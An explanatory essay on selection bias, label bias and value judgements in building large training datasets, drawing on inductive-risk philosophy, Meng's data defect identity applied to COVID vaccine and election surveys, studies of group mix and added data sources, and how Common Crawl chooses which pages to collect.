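# Selection Bias and Value Judgements in Building Very Large Training Datasets

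## How very large training datasets are made, and what bias and neutrality mean here

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine learning model learns. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the examples are passages of text, and the model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses a very large general dataset, mostly from the public web. Image models learn from pictures with captions, and models that sort patients or job applicants learn from records. For all these datasets, people decide which examples to include or leave out and what label to give each one. A label is the category or value the model learns to predict.

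Builders of web text datasets have to choose which pages to include. Most open text datasets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, or 11 petabytes, in November 2023, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. A lot of this is near-identical shop listings and machine-made filler, and every page takes computing time to process. The survey adds that experiments on which selections work are expensive, so only a few organisations have this knowledge, and many of them do not publish it. Outsiders can study the choices closely mainly where a dataset's makers have published how they built it.

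### One page's route into a dataset

Suppose a retired nurse in Aberdeen writes a blog post, half in English and half in Scots, on how to dress a burn at home.

The nurse decides whether to publish the post. A neighbour who knows just as much about burns but has never written online is already excluded from the dataset. Next, a crawler, a program that fetches web pages by following links, has to find the post. The crawler's operators decide which links to follow and how often to come back. The blog's host decides whether to allow the visit, using a file called robots.txt that lists what crawlers may fetch, though compliance is voluntary.

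The crawler downloads code with some text inside it. An extraction program strips out the formatting tags, and its makers decide which parts of a page count as text. The post itself surely counts, but the readers' comments may not, including one that corrects the nurse on a point about ice. A language identifier then scores the text for each language it can recognise. The builders decide which languages they want and how high the score must be. If the post scores 0.6 for English and the cut-off is 0.65, it is excluded.

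Suppose it scores 0.7 and forty other sites have copied it. Builders decide how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates, and how many copies to keep. Removing copies saves computation and makes a model less likely to memorise passages word for word. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that it also changes how often a given fact appears in the training data.

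Then come the filters, the rules or models that remove examples before training. A simple rule might drop very short documents. A blocklist drops documents that contain certain words, which is awkward for a post about burns on intimate parts of the body. A quality classifier scores documents by how closely they match examples or criteria its makers call good. Albalak and colleagues describe all such devices in the same two parts. A utility function *v* assigns each document *x* a number, and a selection mechanism turns the number into a decision, often with a threshold *t*:

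$$\text{keep } x \text{ if } v(x) > t$$

In one illustration, the function *v* gives the likelihood that a document is a Wikipedia article, and the threshold *t* is 0.9. The dataset's builders have to choose both.

The last decision before training is how much of each source to use. Suppose the builders have 900 billion tokens of web text and 100 billion tokens of books, and want a training run of a trillion tokens that is 70% web text and 30% books. The run then uses 700 billion web tokens, so an average web page appears 0.78 times, and 300 billion book tokens, so an average book appears three times. A sentence in a book therefore appears almost four times as often as a sentence in the nurse's post. Albalak and colleagues note that builders very commonly set such weights for a whole source at once. The post therefore gets the same weight as web text in general, however good it is.

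The developers' last decision at this stage is how long to train the model, which determines how many times it trains on the post. Developers select other data for later stages, which train the model to follow instructions or suit human preferences.

Not every team runs all of these steps, or runs them in this order. More importantly, their effects compound. If each of six steps keeps 95% of pages in standard English and 90% of pages in Scots, the five-point gap at any single step would cause little concern, but after all six, 74% of the English pages remain and 53% of the Scots ones.

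### Three kinds of bias

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the examples in a dataset and the population that people take them to represent. A larger sample reduces differences due to chance, but it does not remove selection bias, because a rule that tends to drop text in Scots will do so at any scale. Frauen and colleagues give three ways that curating a pretraining dataset can introduce selection bias: toxicity filters may remove more text in dialect, filters built around English may shift the range of topics, and deduplication may change how often a fact appears.

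The definition needs a population, and nobody has quite settled which one to use for a general language model. It could be everything on the web, everyone who will use the model, or humanity. Albalak and colleagues start from a common statistical standard, under which the best dataset is the one that most closely matches the data the model will be evaluated on. That standard works for a model that reads insurance claims, but they concede that the target is much less well defined for a general-purpose model, and that a target such as "high-quality" text is ambiguous. So two people can agree on every count in an audit, an outside examination of a dataset, and still disagree about whether the dataset is biased, because they are comparing it with different targets.

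Label bias is a systematic gap between the label on an example and what the label is supposed to record. Even if the examples belong in the dataset and represent the right population, the model will still learn something false. For instance, annotators of hospital photographs might label men in scrubs "surgeon" and women in scrubs "nurse", whatever their actual jobs. Frauen and colleagues describe an automated judge that scores language models' answers and systematically favours long ones. They write that without unbiased human ratings for comparison, more judged examples only make the biased estimate more precise. Pretraining on text mostly avoids label bias because the next token serves as the label. But the classifiers that filter the text are often trained on labels, and they pass on the errors in those labels.

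The remaining kind is bias that already exists in the world. Suppose that nine in ten surgeons in some country are men. A perfectly fair, correctly labelled sample of photographs will teach a model that surgeons there are usually men, even though there was no measurement error. A builder who evens out the numbers may have excellent reasons, but is deliberately introducing selection bias relative to the country as it is. People who say "the data are biased" often do not say which kind they mean, and the remedies conflict, because more faithful sampling reduces selection bias but reproduces the world's bias more exactly.

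### The claim that enough data need no interpreter

A view popular in the late 2000s holds that problems like these fade as datasets grow. Its best-known statement is *The End of Theory*, an essay in *Wired* by the magazine's editor in chief, Chris Anderson (2008), who argued that very large datasets make scientific models unnecessary. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," Anderson wrote, and "Correlation is enough." The essay criticizes theory and never calls data neutral, but its argument easily leads to the idea that results reached without a hypothesis are free of anyone's preconceptions.

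Anderson's main example was Google, which he said does not need to know why one page is better than another because the statistics of incoming links are good enough. Another was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who began sequencing DNA from much of the ocean in 2003 and discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other life without knowing what any of them looked like. Both examples involve more choice than Anderson allowed. Ranking pages by their links depends on a view about what makes a page good, and a page with few links does badly whatever its merits. Venter's expedition retraced Captain Cook's voyage, so its catalogue covers the water along that route, and a sequence counts as new only if it differs from those already in the database.

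Within three days, *The End of Theory?* (2008), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), called the essay a new low point for *Wired*. Two researchers at Microsoft, boyd and Crawford (2012), gave a fuller answer in *Critical Questions for Big Data*. They treated the faith in size as part of big data itself, a "mythology" that gives large datasets an aura of truth and objectivity. They argued that cleaning data is inherently subjective, because somebody has to decide which attributes and variables to count and which to ignore. They also distinguished big data from whole data. Twitter was then a favourite source for social research, and news reports emphasised how many millions of "people" a study covered. Yet some people had several accounts, some accounts were automated, and by the company's own figures 40% of active users signed in only to read. Most researchers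 saw a feed of about 10% or 1% of public tweets and could not tell how the company had drawn it.

One of their examples is almost exactly like the filtering of training data. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people tweet about various topics, but Twitter has already removed tweets containing references to pornography or spam. The measured frequencies will be wrong, and collecting more tweets will not correct them.

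The article offers arguments and illustrations but does not measure any of the distortions it describes. It also does not refute all of Anderson's case. Language models learned to translate and write code without a linguist supplying the grammar, so his narrower claim that prediction does not need an explicit theory has held up fairly well. That claim is strongest where the data come from the same people and tasks that the model will serve, as with a search company's records of its own advertisements, and weakest where somebody wants to generalise to people who are not in the data.

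### Why a threshold is a value judgement

Choices in cleaning data can be subjective without mattering much. A value-laden choice is more specifically one that evidence alone cannot settle, because it depends on what one counts as good, important or harmful. The clearest argument that technical work contains such choices is about seventy years old and does not concern computers.

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. In his view, the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, even when the statistics are identical.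 The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Rudner placed the judgement at the end of an inquiry, when the scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that it also enters much earlier, in the choice of method and the description of the data, so the argument also applies to datasets. Her main case is a 1978 cancer study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists read the same slides of rat liver three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 could not agree and settled the labels by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless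 will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and regulators will then tend to set limits that are too loose. Calling every borderline slide malignant has the opposite effect. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading.

The same reasoning applies to a filter. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 documents are harmful by some agreed definition and the other 900 are acceptable. A classifier scores each document from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning the document is more likely to be harmful.

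| | Remove above 0.5 | Remove above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, removed | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful, wrongly kept | 10 | 40 |
| Acceptable, wrongly removed | 135 | 18 |
| Acceptable, kept | 765 | 882 |
| Total errors | 145 | 58 |

Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 30 more harmful documents and loses 117 more acceptable ones. By total errors, 0.8 wins easily. But that count assumes that both errors are equally bad. Let a wrongly kept document be *c* times as bad as a wrongly removed one. The stricter threshold is then better when

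$$10c + 135 < 40c + 18, \quad\text{that is, when } c > 3.9$$

Someone who fears that the harmful documents will teach a model to help poisoners may set *c* at 50. If the harm is mild rudeness, *c* may well be below 1. Testing the classifier on more documents would make the table more precise but would not determine *c*. A better classifier could reduce both errors, though it will still leave borderline cases.

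The errors may also fall unevenly across groups. Suppose that 100 of the 900 acceptable documents are in Scots, and that the classifier, which has seen little Scots, wrongly removes 45 of them at the strict threshold and 6 at the lenient one. Scots then falls from 11.1% of the acceptable text to 10.7% under the lenient threshold and 7.2% under the strict one. Douglas noted the same pattern in the rat liver slides, where the borderline cases clustered in the high-dose groups. When most of the doubtful cases are in one group, anyone can foresee which way mistakes will push the result.

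### The defence of the value-free ideal

Many philosophers resist Rudner's conclusion, and they defend a more modest ideal than a scientist with no values. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel states the ideal as a demand that scientists avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements, such as moral or political ones, "as much as possible", so one unavoidable judgement does not refute it.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a test shows that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free from live virus. A physician wants it for children and a veterinarian wants it for pet monkeys. No single verdict of "safe" suits both, so Jeffrey argued that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis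 about what the probability is. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept such hypotheses either, but admitted that great difficulties remained.

Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, added the political argument that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, rather than a handful of experts through their findings. He argued that where the evidence is thin, scientists can report a range or say what follows under each assumption. Betz also noticed a gap in Rudner's argument, since a scientist who settles an arbitrary choice by rolling a die has not obviously endorsed any particular value. More recently, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, have argued that scientific thresholds are not arbitrary in the sense the critics' argument requires, and that bringing in social values makes matters worse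 because people have no shared way to settle disagreements about them. Douglas answers the older forms of the defence by arguing that scientists' statements carry authority and do damage when they are wrong, and that many of the risky choices happen so early in the work that no public decision-maker sees them.

Jeffrey's defence suggests a good practice for datasets, which is to publish each document's score with the text so that others can set their own thresholds, as his physician and veterinarian do. The defence stops working when someone trains a model, because each document is then either in the training data or out of it, and the developer is no longer reporting a probability. Jeffrey argued that values belong with the person who acts, and a developer who trains a model is acting. So one can reject Rudner's view of science and still hold that the final threshold involves a value judgement.

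Training one model on each version of the data and keeping whichever scores better can settle the choice of threshold, but only once everyone agrees on the score. Albalak and colleagues list several aims that builders pursue, including better performance, lower cost and less toxic output, and a threshold that is best for one can be poor for another. The experiment therefore moves the value judgement into the choice of test, where it is at least easier to see. As with Betz's die, a team that copies a threshold from an earlier project may have had no values in mind. The choice is still value-laden in the sense used here, because the term refers to what it would take to justify the threshold, not to anyone's motives.

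This gives little support to the slogan that all data are value-laden. If every dataset is value-laden, saying so doesn't help distinguish a careful dataset from a careless one or show a builder what to change. Rudner called the usual arguments of this type (that having a science at all involves a value judgement, or that scientists are only human) "utterly too frail", and wanted people to be precise about which judgements an inquiry contains. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, are more specific, identifying the definition of a quality filter as one place where developers' values enter.

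Frauen and colleagues supply a form for the complete claim. Write *Y(a)* for the outcome under the choice somebody made and *Y(a′)* for the outcome under an alternative. The effect of the choice is the average difference between them:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a) - Y(a')]$$

Anyone who says that a choice biased a dataset or a model should be able to state what the alternative was and how much difference the choice made, such as how much less Scots text one filter threshold leaves than another. For a dataset, they can often measure this by running the filter at both thresholds and counting. Measuring the effect on a model is much harder because retraining a large model for every alternative is often infeasible, so developers rely on rules of thumb and small-scale experiments.

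## Vaccine surveys: why a larger sample does not correct a skewed one

People who run surveys face the same problem of skewed samples as people who build training datasets, but they can occasionally check their results against a correct figure published by someone else. In the spring of 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was compiling counts of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine while several surveys were asking Americans whether they had had one. Although no machine learning model was involved, comparing the surveys with the CDC counts gives an unusually clean measurement of how much error a skewed sample causes and how little a larger sample helps.

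### Three surveys and a count of doses

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues checked three online surveys of US adults against the CDC's figures for January to May 2021. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the largest with Facebook, which invited a random sample of its active users every day. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey contacted people by text message and email. The polling firm Ipsos ran a much smaller survey for the news site Axios. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members without home internet.

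| Survey | Answers | Margin of error, March | Overestimate, mid-May | Same, if the CDC count is 5% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | ±0.2 points | 17 points | 14 to 20 |
| Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | ±0.8 points | 14 points | 11 to 17 |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | ±3.3 points | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 |

The margins in the table come from applying the usual formula for a 95% interval to the sample sizes and design effects (the factors by which weighting the answers raises the variance of the estimates) that Bradley and colleagues report. They cover only random sampling error. In the week of 14 to 20 March, 249,954 people answered the Delphi-Facebook survey, which put uptake at 46%. The CDC figure was 35.2%, so the survey missed by more than forty times its margin of error. The Axios-Ipsos intervals contained the CDC figure in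 10 of 11 waves, which is about the rate expected of 95% intervals.

The CDC's count is not perfect. For instance, late reports raised its figures for early April by 5 to 6%. Bradley and colleagues used the revised series and tested how their results would change if it were still off by 5% or 10%. Even a 10% error would leave most of a 17-point gap unexplained.

Part of the gap comes from who answered. Adults with no education beyond high school are 39% of all adults but were only 21% of the Delphi-Facebook sample after weighting, because the survey did not weight by education. People without a degree were also less likely to be vaccinated. Education can't explain the whole gap, because Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship, which neither big survey asked about, and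 rural residence also contributed. The Ipsos tablets helped only a little, since dropping the 21 offline members from one March wave would have raised the estimate by half a point. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted the same wave by age and gender alone, its error grew by one point. Most of the difference between the surveys seems to have come from recruitment, before weighting.

A small sample does not by itself prevent bias. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium online polls, and two of them also missed the CDC figure.

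### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who co-wrote the study, set out the arithmetic behind this in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). In a derivation of only a few lines, he splits the error of any sample average into three factors.

Number the people in the population from 1 to *N*. Let *Y* be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for anyone else, and let *R* be 1 if the person's answer is in the data and 0 if it is not. The fraction of the population in the data, *f*, is then the average of *R*. The sample average is the average of *R* times *Y* over the whole population, divided by the average of *R*. Subtracting the true average gives

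$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \frac{\overline{RY}}{\bar{R}} - \bar{Y}_N = \frac{\overline{RY} - \bar{R}\,\bar{Y}_N}{\bar{R}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Because *R* only takes the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1−*f*)). Substituting that in gives

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

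Here σ is the standard deviation of *Y*, and ρ, the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between being included in the data and the value of *Y*. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every sample, random or not, provided the recorded answers are true.

Random sampling keeps the correlation ρ at around 1/√*N*, not exactly zero. For the roughly 230 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, that is about 0.00007. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, nothing keeps ρ that small.

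The identity also shows what a skewed sample is worth. A random sample of size *m*, small compared with the population, has an expected squared error of σ²/*m*. The effective sample size is the *m* at which this equals the squared error of the skewed sample:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}} = \rho^2 \cdot \frac{1-f}{f} \cdot \sigma^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

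(Strictly, ρ² is an average over the samples that the same process might have produced.) Statisticians have long used another quantity with the same name. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the older quantity accounts for the extra variance from uneven weights but ignores any remaining selection bias.

### What 2.3 million answers are worth

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed, very roughly, that all the late polls put together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large academic survey he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a pollster. With *f* = 0.01,

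$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{0.005^2} \approx 400$$

A correlation of 0.005 between how people vote and whether they answer a poll reflects a tiny difference in response rates. In an evenly split electorate, it arises if 0.95% of Trump's voters and 1.05% of the other voters answer. Trump then has 47.5% of the sample instead of 50%. A random sample of 400 people typically misses by 2.5 points too, so the two are equally accurate. But a pollster with 400 answers would report a margin of error of 5 points, while one with 2.3 million would report less than a tenth of a point.

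The same calculation for the Delphi-Facebook survey in mid-March gives a correlation of about 0.007 and an effective sample size of about 20. The effective sample size was below 10 in April.

A larger sample does not by itself make bias worse, though Bradley and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that small biases "are compounded" as the sample grows. Suppose both response rates in Meng's example double, to 2.1% and 1.9%. Trump's share of the sample is still 47.5%. The correlation is multiplied by about √2 and the quantity factor is divided by about √2, so the error stays the same while the reported margin of error shrinks. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

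Size does help when the data cover nearly everyone, because then *f*/(1−*f*) becomes large. Meng compares a register of 80% of a population with a 1% survey to which 60% of people respond. The register estimates the population average more accurately unless its correlation between inclusion and the value measured is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the limit falls to about 13 times. The benefit depends on the fraction of the population covered, which for a web crawl must itself be estimated.

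Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the 2016 analysis on a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 election and found a similar bias. The correlation between responding and voting for Trump was −0.0030, against −0.0045 in 2016. The number of respondents in each state ranged from 85 to 4,222, yet every state's sample was only as accurate as 12 to 22 random answers. California's 4,035 respondents were equivalent to 13 random answers, and Vermont's 85 to 12. These figures somewhat understate the samples' accuracy, since they count respondents who never voted and leave out the weighting that pollsters would normally apply. The bias can be partly corrected. Adjusting the 2024 answers with the 2016 correlations cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5, but this only works as long as the same sort of people keep declining to answer.

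### The survey designers' reply

Reinhart and Tibshirani, two designers of the Delphi-Facebook survey, responded to a draft of the vaccine study in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccine uptake but deny that a single number can sum up its quality. They had built it to detect sudden local rises in COVID symptoms within days, which requires many responses but can tolerate a steady bias. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew somebody sick rose and fell with officially reported cases.

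They also used the survey to rank the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March, one of the survey's worst days, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well. By the summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. The same answers were therefore as informative as a random sample of about 20 people for one question and of thousands for another. The published version of the vaccine study also shows an improvement in the ranking, with the rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the CDC's rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

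Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that the correlation can rise when nobody's willingness to respond has changed, so its rise during the spring does not necessarily mean the data were getting worse. In their model, half the population is hesitant, and people in this group are half as likely to be vaccinated as everyone else and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the willing half have had a dose, the true national rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 60% of them have, the true rate is 45% and the estimate is 54%, so the error triples from 3 to 9 percentage points even though each group's response rate stays the same.

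The example also supports the critics, because the survey shows uptake rising by 36 points when the true rise is 30, so it overstates the trend as well as the level. Bradley and colleagues found the same problem in the real data, and they add that the Delphi group had itself published point estimates of uptake. The survey could still help users judge whether vaccination was speeding up in Ohio, but it could badly mislead those who wanted to know how close the state was to herd immunity.

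The last objection is that the identity assumes recorded answers are true, and people may claim a vaccination they have not had. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of several answers, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. The big surveys asked only whether the person had been vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues concede that the wording may have contributed to the differences, though they think it could have pushed the Ipsos figure either way. Nobody had asked the same people both versions. So some unknown part of the survey's total error of 17 points may be closer to label bias than to selection bias. The survey's estimate of uptake is still wrong, but there is less reason to treat ρ as a measure of only who answered.

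### From averages to trained models

An average is a much simpler thing than a trained model, and Meng leaves predictions about individuals to a later paper. Whether a skewed sample harms a predictive model depends on what the selection followed. Let *x* be the information the model receives, *y* the outcome it has to predict, and *s* = 1 mean that an example got into the data. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x, s=1) = P(y \mid x) \times \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}$$

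If selection depends only on *x*, the fraction equals 1, and the relationship in the data is the true one. For example, if a survey reaches twice as many pensioners as it should, its national average will be off, but the share of pensioners who are vaccinated will still be right, and so will a model that predicts vaccination from age. But if vaccinated people of every age are twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people, an age group with a true rate of 50% shows up in the data at 67%. A model trained on these data will predict 67%, and more data will only reduce the margin of error around that wrong figure.

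The reassuring case depends on two conditions. First, the model has to be well specified, meaning flexible enough to fit the true relationship everywhere. A straight line fitted to a curve will follow the curve best where examples are most common, so the mix of inputs affects the fit. Second, *x* has to include everything that links selection to the outcome. Household Pulse's estimate was still more than ten points too high after adjustment for age, sex, race and education, so either something outside that list linked response to vaccination or people were misreporting.

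A generative model, one that produces text or images, is less protected from a skewed sample. A language model's next-token probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole text, so the model learns the distribution of the corpus, including its skew. If satisfied customers are half of all customers but write two thirds of the reviews in a corpus, a model that has learned the corpus well will write a satisfied customer's review about two times in three when a user asks for a review without giving any details. The user can get around some of this by asking for a disappointed customer's review, which amounts to supplying an *x*.

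Prompting cannot correct for a filter that drops documents because they contain particular words, since those words are among the outcomes the model has to predict. In the formula, such a filter selects on *y*. A model trained on the remaining documents will give those words too low a probability in the contexts where people use them, however large the corpus is. Later training can change this, but only with other data.

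### Experiments on group shares and added sources

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) tested how much the mix of groups in a training dataset matters. They divided each of five datasets into two groups and varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%, keeping the total size fixed. In one dataset, a model judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer, and the groups were patients aged 55 or over and patients under 55. The other datasets covered book reviews, online courses, incomes, and pictures of animals and vehicles.

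Average error was fairly flat across the middle of the range and rose towards the ends. For skin lesions, it rose when older patients fell below about 20% of the data. The error for each group varied a good deal more, so a builder who looks only at the average can miss most of the mix's effect. Giving the scarce group extra weight during training helped mainly when that group was very scarce, and it helped less than starting with a better mix. On the book reviews, reweighting increased the error.

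Rolf and colleagues summarise the pattern in a formula. With *n* examples in total and *n<sub>g</sub>* from group *g*, the error for that group is roughly

$$\text{error}_g \approx a_g\, n_g^{-p} + b_g\, n^{-q} + c_g$$

The first term shrinks with more examples from the group itself, the second shrinks with more examples from any group, and the last never shrinks. If *a* is zero for every group, meaning that group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model can exploit that, the mix makes no difference. Otherwise, the mix with the lowest average error usually differs from the population's. For example, if a minority is 10% of the population, the groups have equal *a*, and *p* is 1, the best training set is 25% minority. Over-sampling the minority in this case serves the average user, so a representative dataset is not always the best one, even when fairness is not a goal.

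The formula also shows how a trained model differs from a survey average. If a group's share stays at 1% while the dataset becomes a hundred times larger, the group has a hundred times as many examples. With *p* at 0.5, roughly what the fits gave for the animal and vehicle pictures, the first term falls to a tenth of its earlier value. With *p* at 0.2, as for the older patients' lesions, it falls to about 40%. Scale therefore helps an under-represented group, which the survey case alone would not suggest. But Rolf and colleagues drew each group's examples fairly from that group. Their experiments did not cover a dataset that holds plenty of older patients but only those who could afford a specialist.

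The formula is better for describing past results than for planning new datasets. When Rolf and colleagues fitted it to small pilot samples of book reviews and used it to estimate the best share of one genre in a larger dataset, the estimates over ten trials ranged from almost nothing to 82%. More recently, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) rejected the usual assumption that more data from an under-represented group will always help that group. It uses how separable the groups are in a model's internal representation of the data to predict whether the mix will matter. The paper also warns that people could misuse this finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

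Dataset builders can seldom add more data from the same source. They usually add a new source, which changes the mix of the data as well as its size. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this with records from intensive care units in 12 US hospitals. They trained more than 28,000 models to predict from the records which patients would die. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as being at higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

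Shen and colleagues found that adding a second hospital's records to the first's sometimes improved a model and sometimes made it worse. Data from one hospital raised the AUC at another by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01. At a hospital where training on its own data gave an AUC of 0.842, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855 and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, although both additions made the dataset bigger. They measured similarity by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict how badly a model would transfer.

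These effects are smaller and less regular than the survey errors. Each test set held 400 patients, with about 20 to 40 deaths at the death rates of most of these hospitals, so a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence. One type of neural network gained slightly at one hospital even from the three least similar sources, which fits the common view that such models benefit more from extra data. The results for the worst-served patient group were erratic, probably because the groups were so small. Adding the three most similar sources raised that group's accuracy from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowered it from 75% to 50% at another.

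### Where the analogy with a survey breaks down

The data defect correlation cannot be calculated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has *R* = 1. The calculation also needs the true average from another source, such as election results or the CDC's dose counts. Nobody publishes the true figure for most of what a language model learns from a web corpus, such as how often people are rude to each other or what they think of their neighbours.

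A corpus also has a separate correlation for every question anyone might put to a model trained on it, so there is no single one to find. The vaccine survey likewise had one for national uptake and would have had others for income or dog ownership. Meng makes the same point about data in general, arguing that its quality always depends on the particular study. A corpus can be badly skewed on what people think of vaccines and perfectly good for learning how to spell "vaccine". Many tasks are more like learning to spell than like measuring opinion, which is one reason models trained on very unrepresentative text can still be so useful.

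The hardest problem is that the identity starts with a population numbered from 1 to *N*, and a web corpus has no agreed population. On support for vaccination, the same text would have one error and one correlation if the population were all living adults, and quite different ones if it were the model's users. It might even overstate support among the adults and understate it among the users. The surveys did not have this problem, because all three and the CDC count referred to adults in the United States.

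## Common Crawl: which web pages are collected and which are closed to collection

Common Crawl's archive is the closest thing most open text datasets have to a list of the population they sample from, and no later filter can restore a page that its crawler never visited. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla, reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them were trained on a filtered version of the archive. Filtered Common Crawl data supplied more than 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3.

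Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 after leaving Google, where he had begun to worry that the company's data would give it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted researchers and small firms to have the kind of web data that only a large search company could collect. Elbaz spoke of creating a "neutral data company". He meant a business he founded a year later, but Baack thinks the phrase also fits Common Crawl's aims. The staff remove as little as possible. They leave in hate speech, for instance, because somebody may want to measure how common it is. Baack objects that an archive left uncurated in this way can still be far from neutral, because the crawler fetches only a selection of pages. The staff also reject the popular idea that the archive holds the whole web, and their main crawl engineer told Baack that its share is "very, very small".

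### How the crawler chooses addresses

In August 2023, Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion web addresses, far more than its crawler fetches in any one month. Crawls have since become smaller, and the organisation counts 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl.

Until 2016, many of the addresses came from lists that other organisations donated, above all the search engine start-up blekko. When the donations dwindled, the obvious alternative was to follow every link on every page, but this leads a crawler into spam, including networks of junk pages that can trap it for good. The engineers decided to rank domains (a domain is a site's registered name, such as wikipedia.org) by a measure called harmonic centrality. If *d(u, v)* is the smallest number of links that lead from domain *u* to domain *v*, the score of *v* is

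$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

A domain that links directly to *v* adds 1 to the score, a domain two steps away adds a half, and a domain with no path to *v* adds nothing. The engineers chose this measure because they consider it better than the alternatives at keeping out spam.

Every domain counts equally as a starting point, but a domain's score still depends heavily on which domains link to it. Suppose a million domains link to an encyclopedia and 20 million more are two steps away, which gives it a score of 11 million. A small charity linked only from the encyclopedia is two steps from the first group and three from the second, so it scores about 7.2 million. A local history society has links from fifty neighbouring sites, but no other domain links to those sites, so it scores 50. Baack writes that this way of ranking makes the domains of "digitally marginalized communities"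 less likely to be included, and the example shows why they gain little by linking to each other.

The crawler then adds points to the scores of addresses it has not fetched recently, and fetches every address that scores above a threshold. The engineers adjust this threshold until the crawl reaches its planned size. A domain's score also determines how many of its pages the crawler may fetch, so even Wikipedia, which is in every crawl, is never included in full. About half the addresses in any crawl have been in an earlier one.

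Common Crawl's director defended the size cap to Baack by saying that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. That is probably true on average. It also means that the organisation measures quality by links, which reflect what people who build websites find worth pointing to.

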